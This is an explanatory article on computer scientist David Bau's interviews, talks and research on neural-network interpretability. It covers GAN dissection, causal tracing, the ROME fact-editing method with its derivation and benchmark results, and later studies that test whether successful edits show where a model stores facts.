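# David Bau's interviews and talks on model editing and interpretability

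## Who is David Bau, and where has he explained his work in public?

David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. He works on interpretability, the study of how the inner workings of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Neural networks run today's chatbots and image generators. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a network until its outputs are good, but engineers can't tell how the network works just by reading those numbers. Bau also co-developed ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

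In June 2026 he told Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who hosts the podcast The Good Fight, that many of the questions about how a network works come down to two: "what does it know, and what does it use?" For example, a chatbot's internal numbers may contain a good estimate of whether the user is a man or a woman, but that estimate might not affect any of its answers. To find out, a researcher has to change the estimate, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. Bau said the most exciting thing one can do with these models is ask this kind of question: "if your thought had been different, what would happen?"

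### From software to research

Bau came to the subject after two decades in the software industry. According to his CV, he earned a degree in mathematics from Harvard in 1992 and a master's in computer science from Cornell in 1994. He wrote a textbook, *Numerical Linear Algebra*, with his Cornell adviser, Lloyd Trefethen. At Microsoft he worked on the programmable engine inside Internet Explorer and on parts of the .NET platform. He then led the design of a programming tool at Crossgain and BEA Systems. From 2004 to 2015 he was at Google, where he created the chat service Google Talk and later led teams on Image Search. His Northeastern University staff page, *David Bau*, gives a shorter version of this history that omits Microsoft.

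He began a doctorate at MIT in 2015 under Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher. In *Network Dissection*, a blog post announcing his first paper there, Bau (2017) explained why he chose the topic. He described deep networks as self-programming systems of incomprehensible complexity, and complained that engineers had nonetheless been "busy stitching these opaque systems into our everyday lives". The paper proposed a way to measure how far people can interpret a network's parts, on the principle that improving something starts with measuring it. He completed his dissertation, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, in 2021. After a year as a postdoctoral fellow in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard, he joined Northeastern in 2022. Since 2024 he has also directed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which gives outside researchers access to the internals of large models.

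Bau still talks about networks like an engineer. He tells students that they can "trace and debug" a model's calculations. In *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, on his lab's home page, he describes training as "a blind optimization procedure" in which programmers define the objective but not the solution that emerges. The same page compares one mechanism in a language model to the filter function a programmer would write to pick the fruit out of a list. Bau treats a trained network as a program that nobody wrote, and he expects to find working parts in it. Much of his research amounts to testing that assumption about how networks organise themselves.

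### The ideas his listeners need

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. In the simplest case, a layer computes $f(Wx)$, where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ is a table of numbers belonging to the layer, and $f$ is a fixed operation such as replacing every negative number with zero.

The numbers in $W$ are the weights, which are set during training. Bau told Mounk that training strengthens a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. The weights then stay fixed while people use the network. The numbers in $x$ and the outputs of each layer are the activations, which differ for every input. Editing a fact with ROME changes weights, whereas flipping a chatbot's estimate of the user's gender mid-conversation changes activations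 and does not affect the next conversation.

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer, so its activations form a grid of tokens by layers. It updates them with attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks called MLPs, which work on each token's vector separately. A decoder then turns the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

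In a class he taught in February 2026, Bau used the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", which a good model completes with "trumpet", to discuss where in the grid that knowledge is. He said that a researcher who merely looks for information about Miles Davis finds it almost everywhere, more strongly in some places than in others. Before anyone ran experiments inside networks, that encouraged a picture he mocked as a "mysterious information gas", in which some Miles Davis goes in, bounces around, and comes out as a trumpet. But when researchers change activations, most changes have no sensible effect on the output and a few change it decisively, so the network uses only a small part of the information it holds. As a medical comparison, Bau said that healthy people may well carry different library cards from overweight people, but handing out new cards will not make anybody thinner.

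A representation is the pattern of activations that carries a piece of information. Bau's best illustration, from the June 2026 conversation, is translating the word for cat between Spanish and Portuguese. The word is *gato* in both languages, so a model could simply copy it. To see whether it does, Bau used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoder to the activations of earlier layers as if they were the last. About halfway through some fifty layers, the decoder gives English words like "feline" and "cat", and sometimes the Chinese word for cat. *Gato* reappears only in later layers.

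Bau interprets the middle stage as a representation of the concept, independent of any language. The observation fits his interpretation and rules out the simplest copying explanation as a full account. But English words would also appear at the midpoint if the model translated by way of English, and only the Chinese readings are evidence against that. The logit lens also falls on the "know" side of his distinction. It shows that the idea of a cat is present at layer 25, but an intervention is needed to determine whether the model needs it there to produce *gato*.

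### The recordings

The two conversations with Mounk are the longest explanations Bau has given to people with no technical background. The first, *How Artificial Intelligence Works*, came out on 30 September 2025. Mounk later recalled it as "AI 101", covering how to build an AI and how it works. Mounk published the second, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, in June 2026. It discusses what happens inside a model while it works on a problem, and whether the reasoning that chatbots display accurately describes that process.

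Much of the second conversation deals with the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together by statistics without understanding anything. Bau says that models work with both surface statistics and meanings, in different layers and parts of the network. When a model copies a text, for example, some attention heads copy it token by token, while others, which his group calls concept induction heads, copy its meaning. These heads translate an Italian passage into Japanese when the context makes clear that the copy should be in Japanese, and they can turn computer code into a different program that does the same job.

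He also discusses a model that he and colleagues trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Each move flips some of the opponent's pieces, and although the sequences don't record the flips, the researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. Bau uses this result against the claim, common in press coverage of Yann LeCun's rival research programme, that a network trained on words cannot model the world behind them. In Bau's account, LeCun argues instead that text covers only what people have thought to write down, which leaves out a great deal that nobody understands well enough to describe, such as protein folding. The Othello result is a much weaker answer to this argument than to the press version, because the rules of Othello fix every flip, so a complete list of moves is enough to work out the whole board.

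One unusual experiment discussed in the conversation tested models' self-knowledge. Bau's doctoral student David Atkinson invented a person and trained models on about a hundred of that person's choices between ice cream cones, which differed in flavour, size, price and other features. He then asked the models to rate numerically how much this person cared about features such as chocolate or a large cone. Large models could state these preferences even though the training had included no ratings. This ability seems to depend on where training put the information, since models could report on it when it was in early layers but not when it was close to the output. Bau says several labs have tried to get models to report on individual neurons and have largely failed.

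He calls the ice cream work very preliminary, and he doesn't give Mounk success rates or name the models. The podcast is good evidence of what Bau believes, how he ranks problems and which results he finds striking, but readers who want numbers will need the papers. (Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and Bau have one on introspection, which the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling has accepted.) Mounk's team condensed and lightly edited the transcript, so its wording needs some care. In it, Bau introduces the logit lens as a "programming method", where he almost certainly said "probing". The free text ends at a paywall, just as the two men turn to how models learn and to existential risk.

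Michaël Trazzi interviewed Bau in 2023 for The Inside View, a podcast with an audience closer to the AI safety community. The interview lasts about 25 minutes and covers model editing, interpretability and safety. Its show notes list time-stamped topics, which are enough to establish what the two discussed but not to attribute any answer to Bau.

The February 2026 class is more technical than any of the podcasts, and in some ways clearer. The students had read the ROME paper, and they could try the experiment on a website while Bau explained it step by step. Software produced the transcript, which contains errors. Bau's remark about what happens "if you probe for the information" seems to have become "did you vote for the admission?" The transcript is reliable for the order of an argument and for examples he repeats, but any single phrase may be wrong.

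The main source for Bau's views on where the field should go is *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a talk he gave in December 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the large machine learning conferences. The organisers had asked for his opinion of a post on "pragmatic interpretability" by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Bau replied with the history of glassmaking on Murano, the island where Venice makes its glass. Murano's transformation in the seventeenth century reminded him of the present moment in interpretability.

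*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* starts from the worry that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. It argues that researchers should therefore pick a stepping-stone goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, along with a concrete task for measuring whether they are getting closer. One such task is stopping a model from developing a particular fault without changing its training data. The post leaves room for projects that begin in curiosity, provided that their results are checked against a task of this kind. The dispute is therefore narrower than Bau's title suggests, since both sides want exploratory work and differ over how soon researchers should have to show that it is useful.

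Bau's CV lists dozens more talks, and their titles show how his audience has changed. Up to 2021 he spoke mostly about image networks, to computer vision and graphics groups. In 2022 his main topic became "direct model editing", and that December he gave a keynote on it at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. He has since spoken repeatedly to safety groups, including at student retreats at Harvard and MIT, at the UK's AI Safety Institute, and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where his June 2026 talk was called *What Does an AI Think That the AI Does Not Say?* The CV's list is incomplete, since it omits The Inside View. The feed of The Gradient's podcast, hosted by Daniel Bashir, lists no episode with Bau between the show's start in June 2021 and early October 2022.

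A few older recordings cover the research that made him well known. In an hour-long colloquium at the University of Washington's Allen School, he is introduced as a researcher from MIT. A November 2022 video, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, combines an explanation of the ROME paper with an author interview, though the repost does not identify which of the paper's four authors speak. The earliest work appears in a short film that MIT's School of Engineering made about his dissertation. The film is about GANs, the image generators in which he first learned to find an object inside a network and switch it off. In *Interpretable Neural Networks*, on the page that now hosts the film, Bau says that people who study artificial networks have the luxury of looking at everything that is going on, and that the need to understand and control these systems has become more urgent as they have grown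 more powerful.

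## How can an object or a fact inside a network be found and changed?

Bau first found and changed objects inside networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. By 2018, GANs could turn a list of random numbers into a convincing image of a church or living room without anyone having labelled the trees or doors for them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) investigated whether such a network still has parts that correspond to trees and doors, and whether those parts cause the objects to appear. They assumed that the activations contain information about trees, since the later layers draw the picture from them, and wanted to know how the network encodes it.

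### Switching off the trees

Each layer in the middle of the generator has several hundred units (512 in the layer they studied most). A unit produces a small grid of activations, which works like a coarse map of the picture, with high numbers wherever the unit is active. The researchers enlarged this map to the size of the image and kept only the places where the activation passed a threshold. A separate network, already trained to label objects in photographs, marked which pixels of the generated image showed a tree, a sofa and so on. They then scored the match by "intersection over union":

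$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the area where the unit is active and $B$ is the area labelled as a tree, measured over many images. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, a high score on this measure, and the tables it picked out differed in colour, material and viewpoint. A score of only 0.05 was enough to count as a match, but human raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels they checked.

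A unit could match trees without helping to draw them, so the team then switched units off by forcing their activations to zero, or on by forcing them to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the object appeared. Most objects depended on several units, so the team searched for the set with the largest effect, typically 20 units.

When Bau and his colleagues switched off the tree units in a network that generates images of churches, the trees disappeared and the buildings stayed. In images of conference rooms, they could remove most of the people, curtains and windows in the same way, but the tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. They guess that the network has learned which objects a scene can do without and which it needs, such as chairs in a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms, where building codes require them.

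The team also switched units on, activating the same 20 door units at a single point in various church scenes. On a building, this produced a door whose size, material and style suited the wall. It worked especially well where there was already a window or brickwork. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppress a door that makes no sense in its surroundings, but the team left open how this happens.

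They also used the method to repair images by switching off units that caused visual flaws. A person looking through sample images could find 20 of these units in about ten minutes. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges found the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the random units. The distance figures come from images chosen because they strongly activated the faulty units, so they measure the improvement in bad images, not average ones.

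### Tracing a fact through a language model

Switching off the tree units affects every tree in the picture, whereas a fact is about one particular thing. Someone who wants a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome presumably wants the Louvre to stay in Paris. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022, later retitled with "Associations" in place of "Knowledge"), Meng, Bau and colleagues set out to find where a model retrieves a single fact and then change it. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is located in the city of" and "Paris".

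To find the fact they used causal tracing, which takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The researchers save the activations for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Eiffel Tower". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Paris" becomes much less likely.
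3. In the restored run, they use the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

They repeated the third run for every token and layer. If restoring a single vector brings "Paris" back, the model's answer depends on the information in that vector.

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, and 1,000 facts that it gets right. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring vectors near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, had a strong effect, as expected, because the model reads its prediction from there. The discovery was a second site, much earlier in the network, at the last token of the subject's name. The effect there peaked around layer 15, where restoring one vector raised the average probability to 15.0%, recovering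 about a third of the drop caused by the noise.

Bau explained the same idea to his February 2026 class by comparing researchers to "little transplant surgeons". He ran the model on two sentences, one about what Miles Davis plays and one about what Yo-Yo Ma plays. At each layer in turn, he replaced the vector for "Ma" in the second run with the vector for "Davis" from the first. When he did this at the last layer, the model still answered "cello", but around layer 12 or 13 it answered "trumpet". At the first layer, neither instrument was likely, which he compared to asking what somebody called Yo-Yo Davis plays. He pointed out that this was a single example, but that "trumpet" was unlikely to come up by chance among some 50,000 possible tokens.

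One student had expected the latest layers to have the most influence. Bau explained that the network is a grid, and information moves across it from token to token. After about layer 20, attention has already carried the instrument to the final token, so a change at "Davis" comes too late. He compared this to sending a car to take him to the gym so that he loses weight. The car helps if it comes at six in the morning, but not at two in the afternoon, when he is already at a restaurant.

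Bau had also hoped to find the answer in the verb. By the middle layers, "plays" might have come to mean "plays soccer" in a sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe. But when he moved the vector for "plays" from that sentence into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, nothing changed. He said it was "just good old plays", though the vector probably holds some trace of the sport.

To learn what happens at the early site, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs, the small networks that process that token, in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors from low layers no longer helped, but restoring them from higher layers worked almost as well as before. Blocking the attention heads instead made much less difference. So the middle MLPs seem to take in a vector that identifies the Eiffel Tower and add what the model has learned about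 it. In Bau's gym comparison, this is like letting the car arrive but locking the gym doors. If the weight loss stops, it was the exercise that mattered.

The pattern has exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token is "Windows", and "Mitsubishi Electric", where it is "Mitsubishi". The method also depends on adding enough noise. The team used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the input vectors, because with much less the model's answers barely changed and there was little to restore.

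### A layer as a dictionary

The editing method treats part of an MLP as a store of keys and values. An MLP in GPT-2 has two matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a long list of activations, which is the key $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value, $v = Wk$, which the model adds to its running vector for that token. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the key would identify the tower, and the value would include the fact that it is in Paris.

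A student asked Bau whether this is literally a dictionary or only a metaphor. He began with an ordinary dictionary, which is a list of words paired with definitions. If every word and definition is a vector, one matrix can replace the list by turning each word's vector (the key) into its definition's vector (the value). A matrix that takes keys of $n$ numbers can store $n$ unrelated pairs exactly. It can store many more if the values only need to be approximately right, but then the pairs interfere with each other. One can look up Miles Davis in the matrix, but Bau knows of no practical way to list the musicians it contains, as one could by reading through a printed dictionary.

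### The edit

Suppose that the matrix $W$ already stores many pairs as well as it can, in the sense that it minimises the total squared error between the values it gives and the values it should give. The aim is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that sends one chosen key $k$ exactly to a new value $v$, while adding as little error as possible for all the other pairs. Bau had helped to work out the solution in 2020, in research on rewriting GANs:

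$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $W$ is the old matrix and $\hat W$ the new one.
- $k$ is the key for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower.
- $v$ is the value that should come out, here one that leads to "Rome".
- $C = KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in the store. It records which directions those keys use most. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 keys that the model produced while reading Wikipedia.
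- $\Lambda$ is a column vector. It contains the gap between the value wanted and the value the old matrix gives, $v - Wk$, divided by a number that makes the correction exactly the right size.
- $T$ turns a column into a row.

The old matrix satisfies $WC = VK^T$, the standard condition for least squared error, where $V$ holds the stored values. Requiring $\hat Wk = v$ adds one term with multiplier $\Lambda$, so $\hat WC = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k^T$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the formula for $\hat W$, and substituting that into $\hat Wk = v$ gives $\Lambda$.

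A column multiplied by a row makes a matrix of rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. The edit can change every number in the weight matrix, but it changes all the rows along the same direction, by different amounts.

A small case shows what it does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Let $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. Then $C^{-1}k = (1,0)$, the gap $v - Wk$ is $(-1,1)$, and the divisor is 1, so $\Lambda = (-1,1)$ and

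$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as intended. It still sends $(0,1)$ to $(0,1)$, because that key is perpendicular to $k$. But it now sends $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$ instead of $(0.6,0.8)$, because this key partly overlaps with $k$ and so receives 0.6 of the correction meant for $k$. If $k$ represents the Eiffel Tower, a key like this might represent another Paris landmark.

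The matrix $C$ is meant to limit such damage. If nearly all the stored keys pointed along $(0.6,0.8)$, the formula would tilt the update until it left that direction almost untouched, but $(0,1)$ would move to about $(0.75,0.25)$. In two dimensions, the update can't protect both. A real key has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room, but the layer also stores far more facts. Bau told his class that some interference is therefore unavoidable, and that researchers still don't know how predictable it is. He speculated that editing a model to move Seattle's Space Needle to Rome might also move the Seahawks' stadium to Florence.

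The formula needs a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the key, Meng and colleagues ran the model on 20 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averaged the keys at the name's last token. For the value, they kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the MLP's output vector at that token, over at most 20 optimisation steps, until the model predicted "Rome". The optimisation also penalised changes to how the model continued "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model would still treat it as a tower. The value therefore came from this optimisation, not from an existing entry for Rome. They applied the edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to the centre of the MLPs' effect in causal tracing. The procedure took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

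### Testing the edits

After the edit, which changed only the Eiffel Tower's city, a larger model called GPT-J wrote that the tower is right across from the Vatican. Asked how to get there from Berlin, it recommended a train to Rome. For comparison, the team tried training the new fact into the attention weights of a late layer of GPT-2 XL. That model could recite that the tower is in Rome, but it then called the tower a symbol of France, and in another answer it said the Eiffel Tower was across from the Eiffel Tower.

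To test this on a larger scale, the authors built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts. They used three main measures. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one after the edit. Generalisation is the same measure for rephrased prompts, such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". Specificity is how often the old answer remains more likely for related subjects that the edit should not affect, such as the Louvre. The table gives the results in per cent for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each tested separately.

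| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on the new fact, limited to the MLP weights in one layer. The constrained version also limits how far any weight can move. MEND uses a second network trained to turn corrections into weight changes. All four methods make the model give the new answer to the original prompt. ROME also handles rephrasings well and loses only 2.7 points of specificity compared with the unedited model, while the other three either fail on many rephrasings or also change answers about neighbouring subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 on the original prompt, 99.1 on rephrasings and 78.9 on specificity, where the unedited model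 scored 83.0.

These scores only require one answer to be more likely than the other, which is easier than getting the model to write the right thing. But for ROME's rephrased prompts on GPT-2 XL, the two probabilities differed by an average of 62.7 percentage points, so the edits typically succeeded by a wide margin. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from edited models. When judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as the one from constrained fine-tuning, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

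Changing one fact can affect other things the model writes. When the team edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model put Loch Lomond next to it. When they changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The edit had changed the developer as intended, but the model no longer treated *Sonic Drift 2* as a game. Edits also work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

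ROME changes only one fact at a time, and its authors presented it as a tool for studying how models store facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed it with MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT can make about a hundred times as many edits at once as other methods could. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT fits new pairs only as closely as it can. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that, with both methods, edits made one after another increasingly disturb other facts. Researchers still use ROME, sometimes without the tracing that led to it. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), on editing moral judgements, uses the default layer of a software package.

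Bau saw the edits mainly as evidence. He calls them the third leg of a tripod, after the tracing and the experiment that blocked the MLPs. The team tried edits at every layer and token, and the edits worked best where tracing had pointed, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Reviewers at two conferences still rejected the paper, and Bau says they found the claim too implausible. He told his class that most people now believe MLPs hold a model's long-term memory of facts, but that this is still "not totally proven".

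## Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Bau treats ROME's edits as evidence about where a model keeps its facts. That argument involves three claims, and each can be true without the next. The first is that an edit changes the model's answer to a question. The second is that the edited model also draws the right conclusions about related facts, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is now in. The third is that the edited layer is where the model stored the old fact. Researchers have since tested all three more strictly than the ROME paper did.

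### Changing the answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing can correct a model's real mistakes. They drew 19,249 questions from three public collections, edited each model on the questions it had answered wrongly, and asked them again. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected 38.5% of the answers on average, compared with a success rate of about 96% on the usual tests. A refined version of ROME corrected 58.5%.

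Most of the gap comes from how researchers had scored edits. They checked each answer token by token, and before each token they showed the model the correct answer up to that point, even if it would have written something else. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let the models write freely, one correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name. For ROME on Llama-3-8B, letting the model decide when to stop lowered the success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%. So in some of these failures, the model had taken in the new fact but didn't end its answer properly.

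The table gives the percentage of corrected answers for Llama-3-8B. GRACE and WISE store new facts in modules added to the model, without changing its original weights.

| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | 1,000 successive edits, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
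| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 |

ROME does best of the five methods on a single edit. After 1,000 edits in a row, almost none of its corrections survive and its score on unrelated questions falls to zero, perhaps partly because its formula has no term for previous edits. MEMIT does better when it makes all the edits in one batch, but no method the team tried in batches reached 30% for 1,000 edits. When the team gave MEMIT 100 facts in five batches, each new batch damaged the earlier ones.

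Researchers are still trying to repair these methods. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites AlphaEdit, which restricts the directions in which an edit can change the weights, and MEMIT-Merge, which handles several edits about the same subject. Such edits interfere with each other because the key comes from the subject's name, usually before the model has processed the words that specify which fact about the subject is needed. So two edits about the Eiffel Tower have nearly the same key but need different values, and a matrix gives only one value for each key.

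ROME is still useful for changing one fact in an experiment, but neither ROME nor MEMIT, at least in the form tested, can keep a model up to date through continual corrections.

### Drawing the consequences

Bau told his February 2026 class that a model edited to put the Space Needle in Rome also behaves as if it were there in other sentences, because "all these inferences are sort of downstream from this retrieval". Cohen, Biran and colleagues had already tested how far this goes in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), a benchmark of thousands of edits with questions about facts related to each one.

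One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Carminowe when asked for a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) or of the founder of Paisley Park Records (also Prince). It should still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling and give the same answer as before about Prince's mother.

The team counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. ROME, MEMIT and MEND still averaged only between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. They scored at least 86.8% on alternative names. But after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.7% of two-step questions like the one about Paisley Park. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical consequences was 53.8% when the team chose subjects at random and 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them.

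Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when it read the new fact, so ROME's shortfall came largely from the edit. In a sample of 200 ROME failures on LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in only 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, for instance by writing "unknown", and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in the rest.

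These are old, small models, and ROME did better on the larger ones, but the results still weaken Bau's explanation. If all the inferences depended on the retrieval that ROME changes, a successful edit would change them too, and many of them did not change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space. That would make them at least partly predictable, a question Bau had left open.

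### Finding the fact

Bau summarized the ROME paper's claim about where a fact is stored to his class as "we'll tell you exactly where it is". For a fact about Miles Davis, that meant roughly layers 10 to 15, at the last token of his name. Meng and colleagues had supported the claim with averages across facts, which pointed to the middle layers for both tracing and editing. But the two averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing where to edit it.

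Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J gets right and measured how far restoring the MLP activations around each layer brought back the correct answer. Then they edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit as

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

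where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

ROME's edits did not generally work better in the layers where tracing found the fact, though they should if an edit works by overwriting a stored fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their changes, and edits to those facts generally worked anyway.

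Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing also predicted little about edit success when they used constrained fine-tuning instead of ROME, and when they scored rephrased prompts or neighbouring facts. These checks matter because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise disguised the subject. Tracing helped with the last task, which closely resembles causal tracing, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success. Across all tasks and methods, it never added more than 3.2%.

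Their explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a strong enough change at one layer may override what several others contribute. They still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. They think tracing shows where information passes while the model answers, but not where an engineer can best change the answer.

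Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them. Neither Meng nor Bau appears to have published a reply. Three years later, Bau's class heard a different argument for the third leg of his tripod, that editing "this little organ" works better than fine-tuning or training a second network to make the edits. But those methods also calculate the change differently, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of where ROME edits from the benefit of how it calculates the edit.

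A later experiment by Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, shows how misleading a successful edit can be. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model's answers more truthful. An earlier method had used probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations, to pick out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. With that method's simple edits, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones, which looks like good evidence that they hold something special about truthfulness.

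Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as training across all the heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen single heads, and five were each enough on their own. None of the five had stood out in the probing results.

The experiment edited attention heads to change truthfulness, which is a broad behavior, so it doesn't directly test whether MLPs store individual facts. It is still relevant to ROME, because ROME also searches for a value that produces the desired answer. If such a search succeeds, it shows that the layer can control the answer, but not whether the old fact was stored there.

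*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, also offers evidence for a broad region rather than an exact location. It traced "Paris" to layer 16 when the prompt said that the Eiffel Tower "is in the middle of" somewhere, to layer 12 when the prompt asked which city the tower is in, and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are single examples, but if the fact were stored in one fixed place, rephrasing the prompt should not shift the result by eight layers.

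*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, blocking MLPs and a gradient-based method all located factual recall in similar places. This agreement supports Bau's view that recall has a definite structure. In one of the models, LLaDA, the layers found by tracing were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33 and edits worked over a much wider range of layers. The Dream result supports Hase and colleagues, who also found that edits could succeed well away from the layers that mattered most for recall.

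Better ways of locating facts might still improve editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the parts of a model that look up a fact from those that later extract it for an answer. Edits guided by causal tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. If that division is right, causal tracing often leads editors to the parts that extract a fact rather than the earlier parts that store it.

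### From neurons to directions

In June 2026 Mounk asked Bau about changing "very specific neurons" so that a model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME can change every weight in a large matrix, so that description isn't accurate for it. Bau accepted the description, but then explained that most researchers now think in terms of vectors instead of single neurons. He considers a concept localised if one can find it in a small part of the network or get at it with "a simple bit of math". Otherwise he considers it spread out, or entangled with other concepts.

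The simple mathematics is usually a weighted sum. In a class recording from Bau Lab (2026), Bau calls this a linear readout:

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

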